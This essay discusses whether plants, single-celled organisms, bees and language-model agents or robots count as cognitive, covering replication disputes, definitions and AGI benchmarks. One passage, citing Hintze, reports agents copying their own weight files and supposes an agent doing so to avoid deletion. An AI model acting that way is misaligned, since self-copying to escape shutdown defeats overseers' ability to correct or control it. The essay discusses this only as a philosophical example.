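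### Peas, fans and lights

Associative learning impresses people more than habituation does. The standard example is Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a sound that came before food. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) reported in *Learning by Association in Plants* that garden peas can learn by association too.

Each seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped pipe and could grow into either arm. It had three training sessions a day for three days. In each session, a fan blew down one arm for an hour, then the fan and a light were on together for half an hour, and then the light stayed on alone for another half hour. For some seedlings the light was always in the same arm as the fan, and for others it was always in the opposite arm. The experimenters kept changing which arm had the light, so only the fan's position predicted where the light would appear next.

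On the fourth day there was no light. The 19 control seedlings, which had no fan either, all grew into the arm where the light had last been. The other 26 had a fan placed so that they should grow into the opposite arm if they had learned what the fan signalled. Of the 13 trained with the fan and light together, 8 (62%) grew into the opposite arm, as did 9 of the 13 (69%) trained with them apart, for a total of 17 of the 26.

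The difference from the controls is striking, but the fan may simply have disrupted the seedlings' tendency to grow towards the last light, so that each grew into an arm at random. We would then expect about 13 of the 26 to grow into the "learned" arm, and 17 or more would do so by chance about 8% of the time. Gagliano and colleagues had shown that a fan doesn't attract or repel peas that have lights in both arms, but it could still disturb a response to an earlier light. They did repeat the main result in a second experiment, where most of the seedlings trained during their "daytime" again grew towards the fan.

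Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, tried to replicate the finding with more plants, 203 in the four main groups compared with 73 in the original experiments. The two original experimenters scored the plants themselves, whereas Markel had an outside observer score them without knowing which treatment each plant had received. The trained plants that had a fan on the test day didn't differ significantly from those that had none. If the fan made no difference, chance would produce differences at least as large as Markel's about a third of the time.

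Markel's control plants also showed only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light, whereas all the controls in the original study's first experiment had done so. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, argue that this made the replication unsuitable. A dog that doesn't reliably salivate at food can't show that it has learned to expect food. Gagliano and colleagues suspect that light leaked between Markel's mazes, which stood closer together than theirs.

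This is a fair objection to treating the replication as a disproof. But Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, replies that the original controls are the surprising ones. In experiments on how plants bend towards light, the light usually comes from one side for at least three hours. The peas had an hour of light, mostly from above, after earlier sessions with light from the other side. Seedlings of thale cress, a small plant that biologists often study, have barely started to bend after an hour. Markel concedes that the mazes in the replication had more background light, but doubts that this explains the difference.

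There has been little progress on the question. MINT Lab, which includes Paco Calvo, a leading defender of plant cognition, also tried to replicate the experiment. Its *A case study of learning in plants* lists 11 problems that anyone attempting a replication must deal with, from planting the seedlings to designing the apparatus. FORRT's database of replications, *Learning by Association in Plants*, records one replication, Markel's, as a failure.

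*Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* (2025) reports that tomatoes can also form associations. After researchers paired ultrasound with drought, ultrasound alone could produce the same response in the plants' genes as drought. The researchers say this confirms the pea result. It supports the idea that plants can form associations, but the study used a different species, stimuli and measure of learning, so it doesn't show that the pea experiment works.

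### A trumpet-shaped cell and a kidney cell

Failed replications can mislead too. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings squirted an irritating dye at *Stentor roeselii*, a single-celled pond organism shaped like a trumpet. The organism first bent away, then spat water at the pipette, and finally contracted into its holdfast, the sticky base that anchors it. When it came out about half a minute later and met the dye again, it contracted at once, skipping the milder responses. After several more rounds it let go and swam off.

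Scientists came to regard this result as impossible to reproduce. Quanta Magazine reports that the only real attempt, in the late 1960s, had used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*. Jeremy Gunawardena and colleagues repeated the experiment with the right species and confirmed Jennings's sequence in 2019. (Markel also used a different variety of pea from the original, though two varieties of pea are much more alike than two species of *Stentor*, and Markel thinks it unlikely that only one of them can learn.)

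*Stentor coeruleus* contracts when someone taps its dish, but after many taps it habituates and stops contracting. If the taps resume after a rest, it habituates faster than it did the first time, even if its initial response has recovered. Some trace of the earlier taps must therefore remain after the response recovers.

*Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that stop a cell from making new proteins accelerated learning, the opposite of their effect in animals. UCSF's account of the research, *No Brain Required* (2026), instead emphasises that *Stentor* uses molecular machinery like that in human neurons. These findings are compatible, because two systems can share parts and use them differently. UCSF adds that learning may be a fundamental feature of life, but one species is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

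Also in 2026, Samuel Gershman and colleagues at Harvard reported associative learning in *Stentor*. They paired a weak tap with a strong one to see whether the cells would learn to treat the weak tap as a warning. Gershman told the news site Refractor that he was surprised it worked, because there was no earlier evidence of such learning in this organism. The important comparison in an experiment like this is with cells that get just as many weak and strong taps but at unrelated times, because strong taps alone might make a cell more responsive to any tap, even if it hasn't associated the two.

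Human cells outside the nervous system can also keep a record of what has happened to them. In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin, Thomas Carew and colleagues at New York University looked for a spacing effect, the tendency to remember something longer after several separate sessions than after a single long one. They engineered two lines of human cells, one from kidney and one from a tumour of immature nerve cells, to produce a glowing protein whenever a "memory gene" that neurons also use was switched on. They applied chemicals that activate the same parts of a cell that are active in a neuron during learning.

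According to Kukushkin's own account, *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, a single three-minute pulse switched the gene on for a couple of hours. Four such pulses, ten minutes apart, had only a slightly stronger effect at first, but it lasted almost unchanged for at least a day. Four pulses also deliver more of the chemicals than one, so the experimenters gave some cells a single pulse as long as the four combined. This switched the gene on less strongly than the four pulses did, which shows that the timing mattered as well as the amount.

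A fairly simple mechanism could produce some of the spacing effect. Suppose a cell responds only to the first three minutes of a signal and then needs ten minutes without it to recover. The cell would respond once to a 12-minute pulse, but four times to four pulses spaced at least ten minutes apart. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) describes minimal genetic circuits for spaced learning, habituation and its opposite, sensitisation. If a small circuit is enough, the spacing effect by itself doesn't show that a cell has anything like the rest of human memory.

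Kukushkin denies that he is using "memory" as a metaphor. In PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just discovered memory processes in non-brain cells*, he says that "it is literally the same process", with the same evolutionary roots and the same use. The shared genes and signals support his claim about evolutionary roots. His claim about use is harder to assess, because the experiment measured a glow that researchers had engineered into the cells, and nobody showed that remembering the pulses helped a kidney cell do anything.

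Kukushkin disagrees with people who think a memory has to affect behaviour. A sea slug that has been given an electric shock flinches more strongly at the next one, and neuroscientists call this memory. If they then remove the neurons that changed, those neurons can no longer cause a flinch, but the change is still there. Kukushkin thinks it arbitrary to stop calling it a memory at that point. He is probably right about the neurons, but we know their change is a memory because of what it did in the living slug, and the kidney cells have no similar history.

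Dodig-Crnkovic cites the experiment as evidence that memory is a general property of cells. This reading is reasonable, if optimistic, but both cell lines come from one laboratory, so it would be useful for others to repeat the work. Kukushkin expects any kind of cell to show the effect and has offered to bet on it.

### What counts as learning?

Ignacio Loy and colleagues are among the main sceptics. In a 2021 review of associative learning in invertebrates, plants and single-celled organisms, they examined an experiment that paired food with low temperature for *Physarum*. The trained slime moulds moved towards the cold, while untrained ones avoided it. Loy and colleagues say the data aren't enough to assess whether the training worked. Temperature affects a slime mould's metabolism and how fast it moves, and Dussutour suggests the trained ones may just have got used to the cold. The experimenters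 conceded there were simpler explanations than association.

Loy and colleagues' other, more general doubt, as Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims report it, is that there is no irrefutable evidence that "learning" in organisms without neurons is even remotely similar to what cognitive scientists study under that name. The demand for irrefutable evidence seems too strict, since hardly anything in biology meets it. The question about similarity is a good one, but the answer depends on which feature is compared. Habituation in *Physarum* is specific to one repellent, as one would expect from an animal, but *Physarum* may store the information in a way quite unlike anything in a brain.

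In *Debunking a myth* (2021), Jon Mallatt and colleagues cite a review of earlier attempts to find associative learning in plants, most of them from the 1960s. The results were mixed, and nobody had replicated any of the positive ones. They raise this in reply to people who take associative learning as a sign that plants are conscious. Their criticism of the evidence is just as relevant to cognition, but their wider case against plant consciousness doesn't show that plants can't learn.

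Animals with brains can also fail these tests. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* (2026) describes attempts to teach flatworms that one stimulus predicts another, using both historical and modern methods. In one experiment, 18 worms repeatedly received weak ultraviolet light followed by an electric shock, but their responses to the light didn't increase over five blocks of training. A failure like this may mean that the animal can't learn the association or that the experimenters chose the wrong stimuli. The one failed replication in peas could have either explanation too, so it leaves their abilities uncertain.

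Defenders of learning in simple organisms also complain that scientists have dismissed some good evidence. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) revisits the work of Beatrice Gelber, who reported in the 1950s that she had trained a single-celled *Paramecium* to associate a wire with food. Gunawardena thinks that other scientists rejected her work largely for ideological reasons, because they already believed that cells couldn't learn. That may well be so, and it is a good reason to repeat her experiments before accepting the results.

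Kukushkin would reverse the burden of proof, so that scientists assume all cells remember in the same way until somebody shows otherwise. This assumption is more reasonable for kidney cells and neurons, which belong to the same body and share many molecules, than for neurons and peas. Gershman makes the more limited claim that different mechanisms can produce the same kind of memory, just as a pen, a typewriter and a computer can produce the same letter. If he is right, finding that *Physarum* uses absorbed salt doesn't show that it isn't learning. But someone would still have to show that it is learning, by testing for several features of learning and not just one.

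### What the data can settle

Experiments can establish which abilities an organism has and how they work. Macnab and Koshland showed that bacteria compare present conditions with past ones. The caffeine test ruled out general fatigue as the explanation for habituation in slime moulds. A larger experiment with peas, run in a properly dark room with outside observers, could do a great deal to settle whether they associate a fan with light.

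As with the rooks, researchers can agree about all of this and still disagree about cognition. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026) gives the example of a wounded thale cress plant, which sends waves of calcium to distant leaves, triggering their defences. Researchers don't seriously dispute that this happens. They disagree about whether to call it information processing in a cognitive sense or sophisticated physiology without a mind, and tracking the calcium more closely won't settle that.

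Research on *Physarum* has produced the same disagreement among experts on the organism. Reid thinks it has many of the hallmarks of cognition, and warns that critics can use definitions to exclude results they don't like. Jules Smith-Ferguson and Beekman, who have worked on slime moulds with him, use the same research to argue for dropping the word "cognition" and discussing "various forms of information processing" instead. Their argument doesn't depend on Reid being wrong about slime moulds.

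Evidence can still affect which definition is worth having. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims compare research on simple organisms with the study of how embryos develop, another subject without an agreed definition. In the 1960s the biologist Ernst Mayr wrote that "the search for homologous genes is quite futile" except in very close relatives. Homologous genes are ones that different species inherited from a common ancestor. Biologists later found that flies and many other animals share genes that lay out the body from head to tail. They didn't need to agree on what "development" covers to make this discovery, and it changed which comparisons they thought were worth making.

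Something similar could happen with learning. If habituation in *Stentor*, slime moulds and people turned out to depend on the same inherited machinery, a definition that counted only people as cognitive would be awkward for anyone studying how that machinery evolved, though it might still suit someone studying how people reason. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims don't expect a revolution. After biologists found that very different animals are built with the same genes, they still had to explain why those animals look so different. They would have a similar difference to explain if slime moulds and people turned out to share mechanisms of memory.

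## Do today's AI systems count as cognitive?

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding software, usually called a harness, that sends the model a description of a situation, carries out the action the model outputs and sends back the result, repeating this until the task is finished. If the descriptions include camera images and the actions move a body, the agent is controlling a robot. Language models and the agents built from them can do far more than a floor-cleaning robot, and the definitions differ more sharply on whether they count as cognitive.

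### What the agent and the robot can do

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent, built on a 2026 OpenAI model, playing games that come without instructions. A player has to try the controls to find out what they do, and then work out what counts as winning. Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of the levels than the median person who had completed them. It kept notes in its own shorthand. One note recorded the turn, the player's position, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. When Astra could also run its own programs, it wrote one to find routes through a maze, another to model moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it observed.

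The results for robots are more mixed. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, including all ten at adding numbers on an abacus. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher, and none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

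How well a language model controls a robot depends partly on how engineers connect the two. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, and do better when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained to move the robot. Some of the robot's skill may therefore come from the controller rather than the language model. This matters more for judging whether the model is cognitive than for judging whether the whole robot is.

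### Ten definitions and three systems

The table applies the main definitions to the agent and the robot, with a honeybee for comparison.

| Definition | Language-model agent | Robot run by a language model | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with sentence-like representations, beliefs and desires (Heyes's conservatives) | Disputed: it reasons in sentences, but critics deny that it has beliefs | Disputed, for the same reason | Probably not: there is little sign of such reasoning |
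| Thinking with concepts (Bayne) | Disputed: it recombines ideas freely, but perhaps only as words | Disputed: the camera connects its words to things, which may not be enough | Disputed: it represents absent food, but may recombine very little |
| Meaning that nobody assigned, in the right kind of process (Adams and Aizawa) | Disputed: people gave its words their meaning, but perhaps not its internal states | Disputed, for the same reason | Disputed: nobody assigned the meaning, but the process may be unlike ours |
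| Offline processing (Chittka) | Yes: it works on a problem between inputs | Yes: it uses notes from earlier scenes | Yes: it remembers food it can't sense |
| Using a model (Webb) | Yes: it predicts what its actions will do | Probably: it works out an answer before moving | Probably: it flies to flowers it can't see |
| Neisser's six verbs | Yes, if text counts as sensory input | Yes: it gets its input from a camera | Yes: it learns and reuses routes |
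| Acting to maintain itself (Maturana) | No: it doesn't produce its own parts | No: people make and replace its parts | Yes: its body makes its own parts |
| Sensing that triggers actions to stay viable (Bourgine and Stewart) | Disputed: it depends which limits count | Apparently: it has to keep its balance | Yes: it has to find food |
| Sensorimotor coordination in a self-producing body (van Duijn and colleagues) | No: it has no body | No: its body doesn't produce itself | Yes: it steers by what it senses |
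| An organism's use of information (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2026) | No: it isn't an organism | No: it isn't an organism | Yes: it is one |

Neisser's definition is easy to apply to the agent in the games. Astra transforms what it receives into coordinates, reduces a scene to a few notes, and elaborates the scene by adding rules that nobody gave it. It stores the notes, recovers them later and uses them to choose a move. The only doubt is whether its input is "sensory", because a language model receives text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or touch it.

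Webb's verdict is the most secure of those based on a demanding ability. An agent that writes a program to predict where the patrols will go, then checks the prediction against what happens, uses a model in much the same sense as her model-based rat does.

The robot has sensorimotor coordination, which is half of what van Duijn and colleagues require for cognition. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, describes tests in which researchers removed one part of a simulated robot's set-up at a time. Without feedback about how its movements had deviated from the plan, its success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. So the robot was using what it sensed to correct its actions. It fails their definition only because its body doesn't produce itself.

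Giving a language model a body therefore doesn't satisfy the biological definitions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) explains why in terms of vulnerability. An organism falls apart unless matter and energy keep flowing through it, whereas a robot can be switched off for a month and then switched back on. The paper uses this difference to argue that AI systems have no feelings, which is a different claim from saying they have no cognition.

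Maturana's definition excludes the agent less clearly than it seems to. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) thinks that language models come close to autopoiesis because they already write code and training data that engineers use to make more language models. They are also bounded, as files on a computer, though they don't build that boundary. Hintze's view seems too generous, because writing training data for a successor is more like having offspring than like replacing worn-out parts. But Hintze also cites work in which agents copied the files that hold their own weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An agent that did this because someone was about to delete it would meet Maturana's requirement of acting with relevance to its own maintenance, though it still wouldn't be producing its own components.

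### A bee on one scale and a language model on another

Under the definition in the table's first row, cognition is reasoning with sentence-like representations, so the agent has at least a disputed claim to it and the bee has hardly any. The order reverses under Maturana's definition, which counts whatever a living thing does to stay alive as cognition, so the bee qualifies and the agent doesn't.

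Definitions drawn from human reasoning and language describe abilities that leave a record in text, and developers train language models on enormous amounts of text. Biological definitions describe abilities that organisms had long before writing existed. Animals evolved the ability to feed themselves and direct their own movement long before some of them could do arithmetic. Engineers have developed these abilities in the opposite order, which is why a robot can calculate perfectly but be unable to do laundry.

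"Broad" and "narrow" work well as long as only organisms are involved. Suppose the reasoning definition covers humans, and Maturana's covers the bacterium, the slime mould, the bee, the rook and the human. The reasoning definition is narrower because Maturana's covers humans and other organisms too. But if a language model also reasons, the reasoning definition covers it and Maturana's doesn't. Each definition then includes something the other leaves out, so neither is simply narrower.

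The number of systems a definition covers depends on which systems are listed, so it can't show which definition is broader. Here the "narrow" definition covers two systems and the "broad" one covers five, but if five more language models were added to the list, the "narrow" one would cover seven and the "broad" one still five. Neisser's definition is broader than both because it covers everything that either of them does, but the definitions can't all be ranked from narrowest to broadest.

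A defender of the single scale could make the reasoning definition stricter, for example by requiring the reasoner to be conscious. If language models aren't conscious, the definition would then cover only humans and perhaps some other animals, making it narrower than Maturana's again. But the defender would need a reason for the requirement other than wanting to exclude machines.

### Does a language model believe anything?

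Several of the disputed verdicts depend on whether language models have beliefs, understanding or meaning of their own. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think they do. In a 2025 book that *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes, they call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans, and say it can know, believe, desire and wonder about things. They argue that people make sense of chatbots by attributing a whole set of attitudes and abilities to them, much as they do with one another.

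There is some evidence that attributing beliefs to AI systems is useful. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's outputs fit together as if they came from a single set of beliefs. For example, a model that puts the chance of rain at 90% should also recommend an umbrella. Early models weren't coherent enough for talk of belief to help much, but highly capable models are coherent enough that describing them as having beliefs predicts their behaviour well.

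A critic could reply that we could also describe a thermostat as believing that the room is cold. But we can predict everything the thermostat does from the bend in its metal strip, so the belief adds nothing. Nobody has a comparably short description of what a large language model will do, so attributing beliefs to it is more useful, though that may not be enough to make the attribution true. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* leaves open whether a belief also requires a particular kind of internal state.

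*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes the opposing side, but grants that language models have rich internal representations and a "functional understanding" that lets them use information appropriately across many tasks. It denies that they have human-like understanding based on a body and experience, unified beliefs or intentions, or consciousness. Someone who accepts Neisser's definition or Webb's could agree with all of this and still call the models cognitive, because neither definition requires what the paper says they lack. The denial matters more for Heyes's conservatives, who do require beliefs, though it isn't obvious how unified those beliefs have to be. People often hold inconsistent opinions, and the evidence suggests that the more capable models have become more coherent.

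A common argument against language models is that they fail at tasks people find easy, so they must lack the abilities behind them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects that this treats cognition as all or nothing, when cognitive abilities vary by degree, including among people. The objection is right about the inference, but it also applies to inferring ability from success. Finishing a maze doesn't show that an agent understands space as well as a person does, just as failing to load a washing machine doesn't show that a robot has no grasp of objects.

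Some people also doubt that fluent conversation involves cognition because of Adams and Aizawa's imaginary program, which looks up every reply in a stored list. That program is a poor description of an agent that works out an unfamiliar game, since nobody has given the agent a list of the right moves. Adams and Aizawa's broader requirement, that the process should resemble the human one, is harder to assess. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports striking similarities in how people and language models represent and process information, but Adams and Aizawa never said how much similarity would be enough.

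The most fundamental objection concerns meaning. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) sets out the philosopher Mark Bickhard's argument against treating representations as a code. Suppose an internal symbol stands for "cat" and the system applies it to a small dog. This is a mistake only by some standard that the symbol itself doesn't supply. If the standard comes from the people who use the system, then they are doing the representing, rather than the system. On this view, an organism's standard comes from its need to stay alive.

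This is a good argument against the view that a label is enough for meaning, but it is less convincing against an agent that acts on its representations and finds out when they are wrong. Astra's program for checking its predictions can detect that a patrol isn't where Astra predicted, without a person pointing it out. Bickhard's supporters can answer that the agent would have no reason to mind the mistake if people hadn't set it the task of winning. But that explains why the error matters. An error can exist without mattering to anyone, as when an unused map shows a bridge in the wrong place.

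The map example also helps critics, since a map gets its meaning from people. The dispute is therefore the same one that Adams and Aizawa started over notebooks, and neither side has a theory of meaning that the other accepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, adds the more practical difficulty that there is so far little evidence about how memory, tools and the ability to act affect a model's cognitive status. The textbook also warns that models' reports about themselves are weak evidence. This is sensible, because models have learned from text in which people describe their own minds.

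### Scoring machines on human abilities

Many AI researchers ask how much of human cognition machines can match, rather than whether machines have cognition. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with abilities about as wide-ranging as a person's. In September 2026 the head of the chip maker NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived, and the president of OpenAI said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or named a test, and that no test is generally accepted. AGI is also a much higher standard than cognition. Most people who study bees think bees have cognition, though bees are nowhere near AGI.

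In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. These scores are now well out of date.

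The framework is a very pure example of Lyon's anthropogenic approach, since its list of abilities comes from a theory of how people perform on tests. Its advantage is breaking a vague question into specific ones. The zero for memory storage is more informative than the total, as Hendrycks and colleagues recognise. They recommend reporting the whole profile because a system with full marks for everything else and none for memory would score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

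The theory behind the list comes from factor analysis, which groups tests whose scores rise and fall together. A person who does well on one vocabulary test usually does well on others, so the tests probably measure a common ability. But the method works only where people differ. Nearly every adult can put a sock in a washing machine, so a test of it would give almost everyone the same mark and wouldn't reveal an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors, so a robot's failure at laundry wouldn't lower its score.

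A bee would score even lower on this test. It can remember where it found flowers the day before, which is the kind of thing GPT-5 couldn't do, but the memory storage tests involve recalling things like the ending of a novel or the name of someone met the previous day. The bee would score roughly zero, as would a bacterium. This would be a serious fault in a general measure of cognition, though it isn't one in a test of AGI.

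Even comparing machines with people poses a problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that standardised tests ensure that everyone follows the same procedure, but not that the test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. A person who can explain the Congress of Vienna can almost certainly remember this morning, but in GPT-5 the first ability was not a reliable sign of the second.

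*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a successor from Google DeepMind, avoids some of these difficulties. It also lists ten faculties, but these include attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge of one's own thinking. It also includes control of a body, as part of a faculty called generation. The paper proposes giving the same unpublished tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Separate scores would reveal a gap if a system were above the median on nine faculties and below it on one, whereas an average could hide it.

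Burnell and colleagues measure what a system can do, not how it does it. For example, they assess memory by how well a system keeps track of information, without requiring anything like the brain's division into short-term and long-term memory. Here they side with Neisser against Adams and Aizawa. They also accept that their list of human abilities is incomplete, since some AI systems can perceive with lasers or produce images directly, which people can't. They expect to revise the list, but until then a system gets no credit for abilities missing from it.

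Hendrycks and colleagues regard it as a "contortion" when a system makes up for poor memory by searching a database or rereading a very long conversation, whereas Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. This disagreement is close to the one over whether the forgetful man's notebook is part of his memory. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what the system remembers, so they want the people in the comparison to have the same tools.

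### Controls from animal psychology

Psychologists who study animals have long had to test subjects very unlike the people their tests were designed for. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) propose that AI researchers borrow these psychologists' methods. They start from the "cognition thesis", that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures if the parts are arranged in the right way. Anyone who thinks only living things can have cognition will reject this thesis, but could still use the methods to find out what a machine can do.

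Some controls guard against missing an ability that is there. In early studies, dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs often failed to find the reward. Later work showed that the container was distracting them, and with better tests they do seem to know that hidden objects still exist. Voudouris and colleagues compare this with language models that got large sums wrong. The models don't receive a number digit by digit but in chunks, which depend on what was common in their training text, and they did much better when researchers reduced this problem. (As a guide to what models can do, the example has aged. AGI Society gives GPT-6 Astra's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, as 97.6%.)

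In a newer example, from the games, Astra's best score was 62.7% with a standard harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. A researcher who had used only the first harness could have concluded that the model was poor at exploring and planning, when much of the trouble was that it lost its earlier reasoning.

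Other controls guard against seeing an ability that isn't there. Clever Hans was a horse in the 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues his owner gave unknowingly. Voudouris and colleagues see something similar in programs that recognise objects in photographs. The programs can be more accurate than people, but their accuracy collapses when someone alters the picture in ways a person wouldn't notice, because they rely mostly on textures and patterns.

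Tests of language models need a control that tests of animals don't, because a model's training text may describe the experiment. If a model answers that it would drop stones into a tube of water to reach a worm, we learn very little, since Aesop's fable and the research on rooks are both likely to be in that text. Burnell and colleagues ask for unpublished tasks for this reason. An unpublished puzzle may still closely resemble a published one, so researchers also need to change the problem so that a remembered answer would be wrong.

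On the other hand, some experiments are much easier with machines. Researchers can run the same system again with one part missing, which they can rarely do with a bee. In tests that 华尔街见闻 reported, a robot had to put a block into a box, and it succeeded in all four layouts. When the researchers removed its record of what it had already done, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement. Four layouts are very few, but the comparison shows that the robot needed the record to tell that it had already tried that movement.

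## Can organisms and machines be compared without an agreed definition?

Researchers learned what a robot's record of its own actions was for by removing it, without first having to decide whether the robot was cognitive. Much research works like this, so comparing a bee with a robot may not require a definition of cognition. Four proposals would replace a single definition with a loose umbrella term, a cluster of properties, a family tree or a map. Each still has to apply to all the systems being compared and show how they differ.

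### Doing without a definition

In *On (not) defining cognition*, the philosopher Colin Allen (2017) thinks cognitive scientists should be no more embarrassed about lacking a definition of cognition than biologists are about lacking one of life. He regards "cognition" as an umbrella term for the particular capacities that scientists test and model, such as memory or decision making.

He compares the word "cognition" with "fish". Most fish are cold-blooded, lay eggs and have scales, but each of these traits has exceptions. Fish don't make up a complete branch of the evolutionary tree either, since land vertebrates descend from them but aren't called fish. Biologists study fish anyway. They also study porpoises and polar bears together as marine mammals, without searching for a feature that defines the group.

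Under what Allen calls "relaxed pluralism", researchers may choose what to study using different and even incompatible ideas of cognition, as long as they are rigorous about the particular capacities they study. He is content to tell newcomers that cognition is adaptive information processing, but he doesn't expect this to settle hard cases. For example, it leaves open how quickly a system must adapt, which matters for plants because they mostly respond slowly.

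One of his examples shows how a comparison could work. When a honeybee swarm chooses a new home, scouts that favour one site send stop signals to scouts advertising another. Populations of neurons can reach a decision similarly, by inhibiting each other. Suppose 60 scouts support one site and 50 support another, and in each round each group silences one rival for every ten of its own members. After one round, 55 and 44 remain, and after two, about 51 and 39. The first site's lead has grown from 10 to 12, and after about twelve rounds the second site has no supporters. The arithmetic would be the same for neurons, or for a group of robots choosing a route.

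The main counterargument, made by Akagi, is that people use "cognition", unlike "life", to settle what scientists should study. Akagi accepts that much of cognitive science can manage without a definition, but he compares the dispute to arguments about justice. People arguing about justice may well mean different things by the word, but it would be odd to stop at pointing this out, because a good deal depends on which meaning they adopt.

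Allen could reply that people should stop using the word this way. He is arguing mainly against philosophers who define cognition in order to keep bacteria, plants and swarms out of cognitive science, and he thinks a new use of the word should be judged by its results. That is a good reason not to ban a line of research in advance, but it is less help to a funding panel, which has to choose before the results are in. The panel could instead ask what a proposed experiment would reveal about memory, which is probably a better question than whether plants are cognitive.

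The same disputes can arise over "memory", as they did over the kidney cells. Allen thinks disputes about memory would still be progress. Researchers can check whether the forgetful man's notebook works like memory by comparing it with tested models of how people remember.

Pluralism allows a comparison between any two systems that fit the same model, whether or not either is alive, and the model's details can show how they differ. But one model may link a swarm with a brain, while different research links a roundworm's search for food with a person's search through memory. No model is guaranteed to cover all seven systems, from the bacterium to the language model.

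### A cluster of tests

Cameron Buckner, in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* (2015), thinks the capacities called cognitive have more in common than that. He takes his cluster of properties from the tests comparative psychologists use to determine whether an animal solved a problem by cognition or by something simpler, such as association. Nearly all these tests are designed to detect flexible behaviour, of which he distinguishes eight kinds.

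| Property | What it involves | An example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Context-sensitivity | Responding to one cue differently in different circumstances | Vervet monkeys that hear a recorded eagle alarm leave the treetops, but hide deeper if they are in bushes |
| Speed | Mastering new problems quickly | Monkeys given a series of similar puzzles learn each new one faster |
| Class formation | Sorting things into members and non-members | Pigeons trained on many triangles respond much less as soon as a shape stops being one |
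| Abstract learning | Learning relations between things | Pigeons tell a set of identical icons from a set with an odd one out, even when the icons are new |
| Multi-modality | Combining the senses | Horses look longer if a familiar horse walks out of sight and another horse's call comes from there |
| Inhibition | Dropping a response that no longer works | Experimenters swap which of two choices earns a reward |
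| Monotonic integration | Putting things in order along a scale | An animal that has learned to pick A over B, B over C and so on has to choose between B and D |
| Expectation | Predicting events and noticing surprises | Rooks look longer at pictures of a container floating above a platform |

The animal is tested on B and D after learning, over equal numbers of trials, that A earns food when paired with B, B when paired with C, C when paired with D, and D when paired with E. Preferring A to E would prove little, because A is always rewarded and E never is. B and D are each rewarded in one pairing and not in the other, so an animal that only tracks how often each has been rewarded has no reason to prefer B. An animal that does prefer B has apparently put the letters in order.

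Even success on this test has a rival explanation. B has appeared alongside A, which is always rewarded, and D alongside E, which never is, so some of A's value may transfer to B. Buckner replies that an animal able to link stimuli in this way may be showing cognition, and that the associations may describe how its brain does so. He therefore asks whether the same mechanism also produces the other kinds of flexibility.

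A process with only one or two of the eight properties isn't cognitive. For example, an animal that gets sick after eating something may learn to avoid the taste. Buckner doesn't count this as cognition because the learning, though fast, is largely limited to tastes and nausea, and the animal can't readily suppress it.

He compares cognition with metal. Metals tend to be shiny, solid and good at conducting electricity, and these properties go together because of how the atoms' outer electrons behave. Mercury is still a metal although it is liquid at room temperature. He suggests that the properties of cognition may also have a common cause, either in the hippocampus and the areas around it or in a pattern of connections that many brain networks share. Across birds and mammals, species that are good at using tools also tend to be good at innovating, imitating and reversing what they have learned.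 He admits that the evidence overall is inconclusive, and that octopuses and insects may remain borderline cases, like mercury.

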